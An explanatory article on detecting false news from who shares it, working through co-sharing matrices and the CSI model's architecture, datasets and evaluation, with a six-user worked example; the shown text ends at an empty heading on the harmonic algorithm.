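# Judging news by who shares it: co-sharing networks and the CSI model

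## What a record of who shared which news can reveal

Co-sharing analysis uses records of who shared a news item to estimate whether it is reliable. Social media platforms log shares, reposts, likes and comments. Each logged action, called an engagement, links one user to one news item. Two users who share the same article are linked through it, as are two articles shared by the same user. Researchers follow these links from articles that fact-checkers have judged to articles that nobody has judged yet.

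The arithmetic comes from 1970s sociology, and by 2013 Facebook was using a similar method against fraudulent "likes". Researchers began applying the method to false news in 2017. In *Some Like it Hoax*, Tacchini, Ballarin and colleagues (2017) sorted Facebook posts into hoaxes and non-hoaxes by looking only at who had liked them. In *CSI*, Ruchansky, Seo and Liu (2017) built a model that gives every user a suspiciousness score and combines the scores with the wording and timing of the posts about an article.

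### The task

Given a list of shares and verdicts on some of the articles, the task is to estimate the verdicts on the rest without reading them. Ruchansky and colleagues represent each engagement as a triple of user, article and time. They label true articles 0 and false ones 1, and their model gives each unchecked article a number between 0 and 1. The model also uses the text of users' posts. The simplest version of the task uses only who shared what.

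The survey *Fake News Detection on Social Media*, published the same year by Shu, Sliva and colleagues, defines fake news as an article that is "intentionally and verifiably false", which excludes satire and honest errors. A list of who shared an article doesn't show what its author intended or whether it is true. A co-sharing method therefore gets its information about falsehood from the labels, and uses the sharers only to extend those labels to other articles.

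A share also doesn't show that the user believed the article, or even opened it. *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles*, a news item from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, describes an analysis of more than 35 million public Facebook posts from 2017 to 2020. Users had shared 75% of the news links without clicking on them. The method can still work because it relies on consistent sharing habits, and people can be quite consistent in how they respond to headlines.

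### The incidence matrix and its two products

The record fits in a table, the incidence matrix M, with a row for each user and a column for each article. A cell holds 1 if the user shared the article and 0 if not. A 0 is ambiguous, since the user may have disliked the article or never come across it.

Here is a small example with six users and six articles, A to F. Fact-checkers have found A and B true and C and D false. Nobody has checked E or F.

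| | A (true) | B (true) | C (false) | D (false) | E (unknown) | F (unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| User 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| User 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| User 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| User 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The number of articles two users have in common is the number of columns where both their rows have a 1. Users 1 and 2 both have a 1 under A and B, so they have two articles in common. Multiplying M by its transpose Mᵀ (the same table with rows and columns swapped) gives this count for every pair of users. The entry for users i and j in MMᵀ is the sum, over all articles k, of Mᵢₖ × Mⱼₖ. The result is the user graph, a network in which a link's weight is the number of articles both users shared. Comparing columns in the same way gives MᵀM, the article graph, where a link's weight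 is the number of users who shared both articles.

The sociologist Breiger (1974), in *The Duality of Persons and Groups*, set out this pair of products for people and the clubs, boards or committees they belong to. He argued that one membership table determines both networks, so a researcher can work on whichever is convenient and carry the result across to the other. The diagonal of MMᵀ gives the number of articles each user shared, and the diagonal of MᵀM gives the number of users who shared each article. Each diagonal adds up to the total number of shares, which is 14 here.

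The user graph of the example:

| MMᵀ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| User 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| User 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| User 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| User 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| User 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

And the article graph:

| MᵀM | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
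| B (true) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C (false) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| D (false) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| E (unknown) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| F (unknown) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Article E has one sharer in common with A and one with B, both true, and none with a false article. Article F has two sharers in common with C and one with D, both false, for a total of 3, against 1 with B, which is true. So E leans true and F leans false.

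Both leans are still weakly supported. All of E's links come from user 2. The 3 on F's false side comes from only two people, because user 4 counts once through C and again through D. The 3 to 1 ratio is a count of overlaps, so it doesn't mean that F has a 75% probability of being false.

User 6 shared only F, so they add nothing to any link in the article graph. Such users are the norm in real data. Of the 909,236 people in Tacchini and colleagues' Facebook data, 69.2% had liked only one post.

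Popular items cause the opposite problem, because they link nearly everyone. Breiger reanalyzed data from a 1941 study that recorded which of 14 social events each of 18 women in an American town attended. Linking women who had attended the same event connected 139 of the 153 possible pairs, so the network showed no groups. He then dropped the four events that shared at least one attendee with every other event. The share of linked pairs fell from 91% to 30%, and the network showed the two cliques that earlier researchers had found by laboriously reordering the rows and columns of the attendance table, except that each clique gained one marginal woman.

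Wu and Hooi (2023) found in *DECOR* that influential articles have many readers in common whether they are true or false. Once they adjusted for popularity, pairs of false articles had more common readers than expected, and pairs of one true and one false article had fewer than pairs that were both true or both false.

Each cell can also hold the number of times a user reposted an article instead of a 1, as in Wu and Hooi's work and *Revisiting Fake News Detection* (2024). A user who reposted F three times and C twice then adds 3 × 2 = 6 to the link between the two articles, as much as six users who reposted each article once. Whether this helps depends on why the user reposted them so often.

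### Why sharers might carry information about truth

People may keep to groups with shared tastes. Tacchini and colleagues start from earlier research on Facebook, which found that users gathered in communities of interest and mostly shared stories that fitted a narrative they favoured. Wu and Hooi justify their article graph similarly, citing echo chambers, which are groups whose members mostly see and share items that fit views they already hold. These groups can help identify false stories only if such stories are more common in some groups than in others, a condition that authors do not always state. If every group shared the same proportion of false stories, knowing which group shared a story would not help determine whether it was true.

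The other possibility is organised promotion, in which somebody who wants a false story to spread uses a set of accounts to push it. Ruchansky and colleagues give an example of three Twitter accounts that consistently shared the same false articles. The accounts may be software, paid people or a mixture. Here too, the signal depends on two conditions, that the organisers repeatedly use the same accounts and that most of what they push is false.

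The two assumptions predict different patterns in the data. Shared taste should produce loose overlap among many users over months, and the articles they share should include many true ones. Removing the few busiest accounts should not change this pattern much. Promotion should produce small, dense groups of accounts that share nearly the same articles at nearly the same times.

They also fail differently. Inference from taste goes wrong when a true article appeals to people who like false ones. In *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, Goel, Green and colleagues (2023) give the example of a Washington Post story headlined "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". The headline was accurate because most Americans had been vaccinated by then, so vaccinated people accounted for more deaths in total despite a much lower risk per person. In the researchers' Twitter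 data, people who also shared anti-vaccine articles from unreliable outlets shared the story disproportionately. A method that judges articles by their audience would be more likely to rate this one false. It would also miss a false story that appeals so broadly that the usual readers of true news share it.

Judging news by who promotes it fails when a falsehood spreads without promoters, or when promoters take precautions against detection. *FRAUDAR* (2016), a paper on fraud in networks of users and items, describes accounts that add links to popular, innocent items to look normal, a tactic known as camouflage. New accounts also defeat the method because they have no history.

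User 5 in the example, who shared B, C and F, could be an ordinary reader with mixed tastes or a promoter who shared the true article B as camouflage. In the first case, the link between B and F is modest evidence in F's favour. In the second, the link is no evidence for F, and the case against F is stronger. M is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires other data, such as the times of the shares.

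### Co-sharing networks and repost trees

Much research on false news uses sharing data to build a different structure, the repost tree, which starts from a single article or post and traces how it passed from account to account. A co-sharing network covers many articles and does not record who passed an article to whom. Users 4 and 5 have a link of weight 2 because both shared C and F, though they may never have seen each other's posts. *Fake News Detection Through Graph-based Neural Networks* (2023), a survey, divides the field into methods that model how one item spreads and methods whose graph covers many items.

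The tree for article F would contain users 4, 5 and 6 and none of the other five articles. User 6 counts in the tree as much as the others do, despite adding nothing to the article graph. The speed and depth of an item's spread through a tree can therefore provide information about it even if its sharers have never shared anything before, while a co-sharing network needs people with a sharing history.

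Researchers usually have to guess the tree of who reposted from whom. *Analysis of flows in social media uncovers a new multi-step model* (2024) explains that Twitter's data attribute every repost to the original post, even when a user reposted it from someone else's repost. *User Preference-aware Fake News Detection* (2021) rebuilds a tree with two rules. If an account follows any of the accounts that shared the item earlier, its repost is assigned to whichever of those shared most recently. If it follows none of them, its repost is assigned to the sharer with the most followers. Such rules are plausible, but *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (2024) warns that small decisions in the reconstruction can change the inferred shape of the spread. Co-sharing counts avoid this problem because they depend only on who shared what.

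### What the labels mean

*Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) sorts the labels in misinformation datasets by whether experts checked a single claim, judged a whole article, or rated a publisher on its record. Finer labels are more accurate but take far more work to produce. A publisher's rating can be applied to everything it publishes with little extra work, but the rating is wrong for articles that are more or less reliable than the publisher's usual output.

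Many co-sharing studies use these source-level labels. Tacchini and colleagues counted every post from 14 conspiracy pages as a hoax and every post from 18 science pages as a non-hoax. Other studies match the web address in a post against a list of rated outlets. One such list comes from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists score outlets on nine criteria. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) uses this list and states that the scores measure the credibility of the source, not the accuracy of single articles.

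Rating outlets has a practical advantage. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of the platform X, points out that when the platform first recommends a post, a rating of the outlet may already exist, but a verdict on the post's claim does not. However, the study's lists of outlets labelled only about 2.2% of the records. *False memories to fake news* (2026) calls it an oversimplification to define misinformation as a link to an unreliable site, partly because the definition ignores everything else.

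The labels in fact-checked datasets don't all come from fact-checks of whole articles. FakeNewsNet, which many later studies use, has a political part and a celebrity part. In *FakeNewsNet*, Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues took the political verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. According to Verhoeven and colleagues, each of these verdicts is on a claim, and the dataset extends it to the whole article. In the celebrity part, Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues counted stories as false if the site GossipCop had scored them below 5 out of 10. Almost 90% of GossipCop's stories scored that low, so they got true stories from the entertainment site E! Online, counting every article there as true.

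That choice affects work based on who shares the news. Verhoeven and colleagues warn that when a dataset has few publishers, a text classifier can learn to recognise the publishers' styles instead of judging the content. A co-sharing model can take a similar shortcut by learning who follows E! Online.

A wrong label on one story can also distort the judgement of stories linked to it. Suppose D is accurate but came from an outlet with a bad record. A source-level label would still mark D as false, leaving F's tally at 3 to 1. Correctly marking D as true would make the tally 2 to 2 and remove the lean towards "false".

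### Measuring success

Papers in this field mostly report four measures, which Shu, Sliva and colleagues define from counts of right and wrong calls. A true positive (TP) is a false article that the method flags, a false positive (FP) a true article that it flags by mistake, a false negative (FN) a false article that it misses, and a true negative (TN) a true article that it leaves alone. Then:

- accuracy = (TP + TN) / all articles
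- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged articles that are false news
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of false news that gets flagged
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 articles are false, and a method flags 80 articles, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 60/80, or 75%, its recall is 60/100, or 60%, and its F1 is about 0.67. Its accuracy is (60 + 880)/1,000, or 94%, but a method that flags nothing would score 90%, so accuracy is a poor measure when false news is rare. Precision alone can also mislead, because a method can raise it by flagging only the few most obvious cases. Doing that lowers recall, which pulls F1 down.

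Some studies report the AUC, the area under a curve that plots, for each flagging threshold, recall against the share of true articles wrongly flagged. It equals the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen false article as more likely to be false than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

### Before 2017

Most earlier detectors counted features of the text, such as swear words and personal pronouns, and passed the counts to a standard classifier. Ruchansky and colleagues argued that the telltale features vary with the topic, the platform and the type of fake news. By 2016, some detectors also used neural networks that learned their own features, still mainly from language.

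Researchers who used information about users chose the features by hand. Shu, Sliva and colleagues list an account's age, its follower and post counts and, for a group of sharers, the percentage with verified accounts. These features describe the accounts that shared an article but not what else they had shared. Other work modelled the spread of news as an epidemic on the network of who follows whom. Outside researchers often could not obtain that network, whereas a co-sharing network requires only a list of who shared which article.

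The nearest forerunner came from spam detection. Companies were paying for fraudulent likes on their Facebook pages. In *CopyCatch*, Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013) reasoned that spammers have difficulty obtaining accounts, so they have to use the same few to like many pages. Their algorithm looks for at least n users who all liked the same m or more pages, with the likes for each page falling within one short window of time. A looser version lets a user skip some of the pages. Facebook ran the algorithm on a network of over a billion users.

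In the six-user example, with n and m both set to 2, three groups would qualify if their members shared the articles close enough in time: users 3 and 4 on articles C and D, users 4 and 5 on C and F, and users 1 and 2 on A and B, which are both true. CopyCatch uses no labels, so it treats all three groups alike. Ruchansky and colleagues, who call CopyCatch the most closely related work on suspicious users, added the verdicts on the articles.

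## Scoring users by the articles they share: the CSI model

CSI stands for Capture, Score and Integrate, the three parts of the model. Capture condenses the posts about an article, hour by hour, into a list of numbers. Score gives each user a suspiciousness score between 0 and 1, calculated from the articles that user engaged with. Integrate averages the scores of everyone who engaged with an article, joins the average to Capture's list and estimates whether the article is false. Ruchansky and colleagues trained the three parts together, using verdicts on articles but no labels for users.

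An engagement is a post about a news item, either a repost or a comment. Calling a story nonsense counts as engagement just as promoting it does, so the user graph links people who do either. Capture uses the text of the posts, but Score uses only who engaged with what, so a person who often debunks false stories could get a high suspiciousness score. Such people are probably a minority. In *FANG*, Nguyen, Sugiyama and colleagues (2020) used a classifier to sort posts about 1,054 other articles by attitude, and found an average of 72 posts per article, of which about 5 were denials.

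### From the user graph to a few numbers per user

A user's row in the user graph has an entry for every other user, which makes 233,719 entries in CSI's Twitter data. Ruchansky and colleagues shorten the row to 50 numbers with singular value decomposition (SVD), an operation from linear algebra that breaks a table into patterns. Each pattern has a strength, called its singular value, and gives every user one number. To get back the weight of the link between two users, multiply their two numbers in a pattern by each other and by the pattern's strength, then add up the results over all the patterns. In symbols, with A for the user graph, σᵣ for the strength of pattern r and uᵣ for its column of user numbers:

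A = σ₁u₁u₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂u₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃u₃ᵀ + …

The patterns are ordered by strength, and keeping only the first k gives the closest copy of the table that k patterns can produce. Each user's k numbers are the user representation.

These are the first two patterns in the user graph of the six-user example:

| | First pattern (strength 6.75) | Second pattern (strength 4.61) |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
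| User 2 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| User 3 | 0.36 | −0.29 |
| User 4 | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| User 5 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| User 6 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

All the numbers in the first pattern are positive, and they are highest for users 4 and 5, who overlap most with the others. In the second pattern, users 1 and 2, who shared the true articles A and B, have the opposite sign from users 3 and 4, who shared the false articles C and D. User 5 shared both kinds and is close to zero. This split comes from the shares alone. It is arbitrary which group is positive and which is negative, and the model can't identify the group that shares false news until the verdicts are added later.

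With only two patterns, the copy is rough. The link between users 1 and 2 comes out at 2.17 instead of 2. The link between users 3 and 6 comes out at 0.63, although they have no article in common, because both have shared articles with users 4 and 5. This is part of the reason for using SVD, since people who have never shared the same article can still get similar numbers if they have shared articles with the same people.

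The blurring also wipes out small groups. Shah, Beutel and colleagues (2014), in *Spotting Suspicious Link Behavior with fBox*, studied how fraudsters could escape detectors that keep only the strongest patterns. They proved that if s accounts all link to the same c items and to nothing else, the group forms a pattern of strength √(c × s) in the table of users and items. If the weakest pattern the detector keeps is stronger than that, the group leaves no trace in the shortened data.

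Strengths in the user graph are the squares of those in the incidence matrix, so the same group has strength c × s. Twenty accounts that share only the same ten articles form a pattern of strength 200, as do 200 strangers who share only the same one article. CSI's Twitter data has nearly 600 engagements per article, so the audience of a single popular story can easily form a stronger pattern than a small ring of promoters who work together for months. Some of the 50 numbers may therefore describe who engaged with the biggest stories.

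Computing the patterns takes less work than the size of the user graph suggests. CSI's data from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, covers 2,819,338 users, so the full graph would have almost 8 trillion cells, most of them zero. The incidence matrix has 13 billion cells and, because of the duality Breiger described, yields the same user patterns as long as the user graph keeps its diagonal. Nguyen and colleagues still consider the amount of computation a drawback of decomposing the matrix. They also say the method poorly represents users who are connected only through a chain of others.

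### Capture

Posts about a story can arrive in the same second or weeks apart. Feeding every timestamp to the model separately would be slow, so Ruchansky and colleagues group the posts about each article by the hour. Each group becomes one input vector:

xₜ = (η, Δt, x_u, x_τ)

Here η is the number of engagements and Δt is the time since the previous ones. The third part, x_u, describes the users who posted. It has 20 numbers on Twitter and 10 on Weibo, which also come from an SVD of the engagement record. The last part, x_τ, uses 100 numbers to describe what those users wrote. These come from doc2vec, which gives similar texts similar lists of numbers. An hour of Twitter posts therefore becomes a vector of 1 + 1 + 20 + 100 = 122 numbers.

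A first layer of the network compresses each vector to 100 numbers:

x̃ₜ = tanh(Wₐxₜ + bₐ)

The model learns the weights in the matrix Wₐ and the vector bₐ during training. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

The compressed vectors then go, in order of time, into a recurrent neural network of a kind called long short-term memory (LSTM). The network keeps a running summary, h. At each step it combines the summary so far with the next hour's vector, and learned weights control how much of the old summary survives. The summary after the last hour, h_T, passes through one more layer to give the article vector:

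vⱼ = tanh(Wᵣh_T + bᵣ)

Two stories with the same number of posts can get very different article vectors if one received all its posts in an afternoon and the other received a few every week. The order in which users share a story also affects its vector, because x_u changes from hour to hour.

### Score

The second module starts from yᵢ, the 50 numbers that SVD produced for user i from the user graph. One layer turns them into a user vector of 100 numbers, and another turns the vector into the suspiciousness score:

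ỹᵢ = tanh(W_u yᵢ + b_u)

sᵢ = σ(w_sᵀỹᵢ + b_s)

The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 for 0, about 0.88 for 2 and about 0.12 for −2. (It has nothing to do with the singular values, which by custom have the same Greek letter.)

The model uses the same weights in both formulas for everyone rather than learning a separate score for each person, so two users with the same 50 numbers always get the same score. About 5,200 weights (50 × 100 in W_u, 100 each in b_u and w_s, and one in b_s) produce the scores of all 233,719 Twitter users. Sharing the weights makes it harder for the model to memorise individuals and lets it apply what it learns from one sharer to others with a similar record.

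If a user engaged with only one article, their user score is in effect a score for that article. Everyone who engaged with the same single article has the same row in the user graph, and so the same 50 numbers and the same score. At least two-thirds of the users in the Weibo data must have engaged with only one article, because the data contains 3,752,459 engagements by 2,819,338 users, an average of 1.33 each.

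Each user also has one score for the whole period. If somebody buys an established account and starts promoting hoaxes from it, the score will reflect both the old owner's habits and the new owner's.

### Integrate

For each article j, the third module takes the scores of the users who engaged with it, a set written Uⱼ, and averages them:

pⱼ = (1/|Uⱼ|) × Σ sᵢ, summed over the users i in Uⱼ

It then appends this one number to the article vector to form cⱼ = (vⱼ, pⱼ), and a final layer gives the estimate:

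L̂ⱼ = σ(w_cᵀcⱼ + b_c)

Suppose that three people share an article and their scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The average is 0.7, a fairly strong hint that the article is false. If 97 casual users, each with a score of 0.3, then share it too, the average falls to (2 × 0.9 + 98 × 0.3)/100 = 0.312. An article shared only by 100 casual users would get 0.300, so the two users who scored 0.9 now raise the average by only 0.012.

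Articles in CSI's data usually have large audiences, averaging 597 engagements on Twitter and 805 on Weibo, so a false story will tend to look better on this measure as it spreads beyond its original circle. The average score also doesn't reflect how many people shared the story. A story with one sharer who scores 0.7 gets the same pⱼ as a story whose 500 sharers average 0.7.

The Capture module partly makes up for this. If the two high scorers posted in the first hour, the user numbers for that hour mainly describe them, and the 97 casual users enter at later steps. The LSTM retains this information until the last hour only if it has learned to do so.

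### Training

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss as small as possible:

Loss = −(1/N) × Σⱼ [Lⱼ log L̂ⱼ + (1 − Lⱼ) log(1 − L̂ⱼ)] + (λ/2) × ‖W_u‖²

N is the number of training articles and Lⱼ is the verdict on article j, 1 for false and 0 for true. For each article, only one of the two terms in the square brackets is nonzero. If a false article gets an estimate of 0.9, it adds −log 0.9, or about 0.11, to the sum. If it gets 0.1, it adds about 2.30, so confident mistakes add far more to the sum than cautious ones. The last term, with λ set to 0.01, penalizes large weights in W_u to make the model less likely to fit quirks of the training data. For the same reason, Ruchansky and colleagues randomly switched off some of Capture's units during training.

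Training sets the scores indirectly. When a training article is false and the estimate is too low, the procedure changes every weight in the direction that would raise the estimate, including the weights behind the sharers' scores. These changes also move the scores of people with similar records who never shared that article.

The loss does not require a high score to mean "suspicious". If every score s became 1 − s and the final layer reversed the sign of its weight on the average (with a matching change to b_c), every estimate would stay the same. The score is also not a probability, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that a user has an 80% chance of sharing a false story next time. Ruchansky and colleagues could learn what the scores meant only by comparing them, after training, with the users' behavior.

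### The Twitter and Weibo data

| | Twitter | Weibo |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 992 | 4,664 |
| False | 498 | 2,313 |
| True | 494 | 2,351 |
| Users | 233,719 | 2,819,338 |
| Engagements | 592,391 | 3,752,459 |
| Engagements per user | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Average time covered per article | 1,983 hours | 1,808 hours |

Both datasets come from Ma, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting rumors from microblogs with recurrent neural networks*. In these datasets, CSI treats each event as an article. An event is a group of posts about one claim or topic, and it need not involve a published article. According to the survey *Automatic Rumor Detection on Microblogs* (2018), Ma and colleagues started the Twitter dataset with 778 events that the fact-checking site Snopes had reported on between March and December 2015, and searched Twitter for the keywords in each Snopes web address. To balance the classes,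 they added true events from two datasets that other researchers had published in 2011 and 2013.

The size of that addition can be worked out from *An Analytical Emotion Framework of Rumour Threads on Social Media* (2025), which reports that 64% of the 778 Snopes events were rumours. That makes 498, the same as the number of false articles in CSI's Twitter data. The other 280 Snopes events were true, so about 214 of the 494 true articles must have come from the older datasets. Every false article was therefore in the news in 2015, while more than 40% of the true ones were at least two years older.

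This could help any model that looks at who posted. Twitter's active users change over the years, so people who posted about one event in 2010 will mostly have other 2010 events in common. A user graph can capture that grouping, and a classifier can then learn to associate the earlier users with true news, regardless of their reliability. The text and timing of the posts may also differ between the collections, so models without user information may benefit too. Ruchansky and colleagues did not report results for the Snopes events alone.

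The false Weibo items came from the platform's centre for handling reported rumours, and the true ones came from general threads. Telling reported rumours from ordinary discussion is probably easier than telling false news stories from true ones.

The records also cover a long time, 1,983 hours on average, or almost twelve weeks, which is long enough for users to dispute a false story in their own posts. Ma and colleagues' method relies on such posts, because its network learns to recognise the doubts and corrections people write in response to a dubious claim. *Automatic Rumor Detection on Microblogs* describes a later model that gave more weight to words of doubt, enquiry and anger than to words about the event. CSI's text features can draw on the same reactions, so its accuracy on complete twelve-week records doesn't show how well it would do in the first few hours.

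### Accuracy with and without user information

Ruchansky and colleagues trained the model on 80% of the articles, used 5% to tune the settings and tested on the remaining 15%, repeating this over five splits. They also tested two reduced versions of the model, one that used only the text of the posts and one that used the text and the timing.

| Model | Accuracy, Twitter | Accuracy, Weibo |
|---|---|---|
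| Best earlier model (GRU-2) | 0.835 | 0.910 |
| CSI with text only | 0.847 | 0.928 |
| CSI with text and timing | 0.854 | 0.939 |
| Full CSI | 0.892 | 0.953 |

Accuracy is a fair measure here because each dataset is split almost evenly between true and false, and the F1 scores are nearly the same as the accuracy scores. GRU-2, by Ma and colleagues, is a two-layer recurrent network based on the words in the posts. The weakest of the other older models reached an accuracy of 0.624 on Twitter.

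The full model would get most of the same articles right without any user information. Adding that information raises accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on Twitter and 1.4 on Weibo. This means about six more correct calls in a Twitter test set of about 149 articles, and about ten more out of 700 on Weibo. On both platforms, it eliminates about a quarter of the mistakes the model makes without user information.

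A gain of six articles is small. With 149 test articles and an accuracy near 0.89, the standard error from sampling alone is about 2.5 percentage points. Averaging over five splits makes the figure more stable, and the gain appears on both platforms, so it is probably real. But Ruchansky and colleagues gave no margin of error, and the size of the gain on Twitter is uncertain.

It is also unclear which part of the model produced the gain. The full model has both the Score module and the user numbers x_u in Capture, while the version with text and timing has neither. The improvement might come entirely from Capture's hourly description of who was posting, or entirely from the suspiciousness scores. Two more versions, each with only one of these components, would have settled the question, but Ruchansky and colleagues did not report them.

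Finally, they built the user graph from all the articles in the data, including the test articles. They withheld the verdicts on the test articles from the model, but the 50 numbers for each user already reflected who had engaged with those articles, which nobody can know about news that hasn't appeared yet.

The model is much smaller than GRU-2, with about 52,000 weights against 621,000. With only 10% of the articles for training, its accuracy was comparable to GRU-2's. Labelled articles are expensive, so being able to train on few of them may matter more to a user than a few points of accuracy.

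### A test on other articles

Nguyen and colleagues rebuilt CSI three years later as a point of comparison for FANG, their own graph-based model. They used 448 false and 606 true articles, with verdicts from Snopes and PolitiFact, and added a description of each article's publisher to CSI's inputs. They measured success by AUC:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Article text only | 0.553 |
| CSI without the times of posts | 0.668 |
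| CSI | 0.691 |
| FANG | 0.752 |

CSI again did better than a model without social information. But the text-only model here used the words of the articles, while CSI's own text-only version used the words of people's posts. The gap of 0.138 therefore includes everything that posts and publishers contribute, so it can't be taken as the value of co-sharing.

CSI performed much worse here than in the original tests. Its original accuracy of 0.892 on an evenly split test set implies an AUC of at least 0.78, but here it reached only 0.691. The new data had 72 engagements per article, an eighth of the original Twitter figure, which gave the model much less information about each article. Differences in how the researchers chose the articles or rebuilt the model may also have contributed. Whatever the cause, CSI's accuracy of about 0.9 applies only to the two datasets on which Ruchansky and colleagues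 measured it.

One of the original findings did hold up. When Nguyen and colleagues cut the training data from 90% of the articles to 10%, CSI's AUC fell from 0.691 to 0.636, a smaller drop than for either graph model.

### What the user scores measure

Ruchansky and colleagues had no list of known bad accounts to check the scores against, so they calculated the share of each user's engagements that were with false items. This share, ℓ, is 0 for someone who never posted about a false item and 1 for someone who posted only about false items. It correlated with the suspiciousness score at 0.525 on Twitter and 0.485 on Weibo. When they averaged ℓ and the suspiciousness score over the users who had engaged with each article, the correlations rose to 0.671 and 0.646.

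This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scores and ℓ both depend on the same verdicts. Training adjusted the scores to help predict which articles were false, and ℓ counts how many of a user's articles were false. Successful training would produce a positive correlation even if the scores had no bearing on what a user shares next.

The overlap is clearest for users who posted about only one article, who make up at least two-thirds of the Weibo users. If that article was false, the user's ℓ is 1, which is just the verdict on the article. For articles in the training set, the comparison then tests whether the model learned the verdicts it was given.

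A cleaner check would calculate the scores from one set of articles and ℓ from a later set, or have people examine a sample of accounts without seeing their scores. Ruchansky and colleagues did neither, so the correlations establish little more than the score's direction (high means more false items).

They next searched the data for biclusters, which are like the groups that CopyCatch looks for but without the time limit. Users with a high ℓ belonged to more and larger biclusters than users with a low ℓ, and their biclusters consisted largely of false items. This finding doesn't involve the suspiciousness score, so it avoids the circularity. It suggests that in these data the people who post about false news overlap more with one another than the people who post about true news do.

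However, the way Ma and colleagues assembled the Twitter data could produce the same pattern. All the false events happened within about ten months, so the same people could easily post about several of them. The true events were spread over a longer period and came from three collections. Weibo showed the pattern too, but its true items came from general threads, whose participants may have had little reason to end up in the same thread again.

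Ruchansky and colleagues also compared users in pairs. The less two users' sets of articles overlapped, the further apart their scores tended to be, with a correlation of 0.36 on Twitter and 0.21 on Weibo. Some correlation is inevitable, since the model calculates the scores from the overlaps. But the correlations are low, so many pairs of users who shared few of the same articles must have had similar scores, as one would expect if the model puts separate groups of false-news sharers at the same end of the scale.

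The timing of posts gives a more independent check, because the Score module receives no information about time. Ruchansky and colleagues took about 25 of the most suspicious and about 25 of the least suspicious users from each platform and measured how long after an item's publication each user first engaged with it. The most suspicious users were among the first to post about false items, but the two groups were about equally quick on true ones.

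The suspicious users also tended to post about the same item several times in quick succession. On both platforms, their behaviour differed more from the other group's on false items than on true ones. On Twitter, they posted in similar bursts whether the item was true or false, which Ruchansky and colleagues thought might be a sign of sophisticated promotion.

The high scorers were early with false stories in particular, as one would expect of people who help to start them, and the training procedure did not directly reward this. But 25 users from each end of a list of 233,719 are weak evidence about those in between, who make up nearly all of an article's audience. Early posts and bursts would also fit an enthusiast who follows a few unreliable pages closely, so these results don't show whether the high scorers were automated accounts, paid promoters or ordinary people.

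## Carrying labels from checked news to unchecked news

CSI condenses each user's sharing history into 50 numbers before it scores anyone. Simpler methods skip that step and give each user a single value, based on the verdicts on articles that user shared. They then use the sharers' values to judge articles that nobody has checked. Tacchini and colleagues tried two such methods on Facebook likes. Other researchers have since added information about publishers, friendships and the wording of articles.

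### One weight per user

Logistic regression is a standard way to estimate a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. Tacchini and colleagues give each user u a weight wᵤ. For each post i, they add up the weights of everyone who liked it and convert the sum into a probability that the post is not a hoax:

yᵢ = Σ xᵢᵤwᵤ, summed over all users u

pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−yᵢ))

Here xᵢᵤ is 1 if user u liked post i and 0 if not, as in the incidence matrix. Training fits the weights to the labelled posts. A positive weight means the user mostly liked non-hoaxes, so the scale runs opposite to CSI's suspiciousness score.

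In the six-user example, articles A and B are true and C and D are false. With a moderate penalty on large weights, training gives users 1 and 2 a weight of about +1 and users 3 and 4 about −1. User 5, who shared one true and one false article, gets 0. Only user 2 shared E, so the weights for E sum to about +1 and its probability of being true is 0.73.

Users 4, 5 and 6 shared F. User 6 shared nothing else, and F has no label, so user 6's x is 0 for every labelled article. The weight w₆ therefore has no effect on any sum that training compares with a verdict, and any value would fit the data equally well. The penalty leaves w₆ at 0, which gives F a probability of 0.27. An article shared only by people like user 6 would get 0.5.

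The method has this gap even when a new user's habits closely match those of well-known users. *Reputation Systems for News on Twitter* (2018), which tests the same approach on tweets, tries to close it with topic modelling, a technique that finds groups of users who tend to share the same articles. A classifier then labelled each article based on the groups its sharers belonged to. This did worse than giving each user a separate weight. The researchers suspected that some accounts systematically retweet one type of news, which would make them better indicators individually than as part of a group.

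Having a separate weight for each user also keeps unrelated communities from affecting each other. If Italian and Finnish users never like the same posts, a model trained on the Italian data stays valid when somebody adds the Finnish data. But the model needs far more weights than there are posts in the Facebook data. Many users liked only one post, and their weights can't help classify any others.

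### The harmonic algorithm

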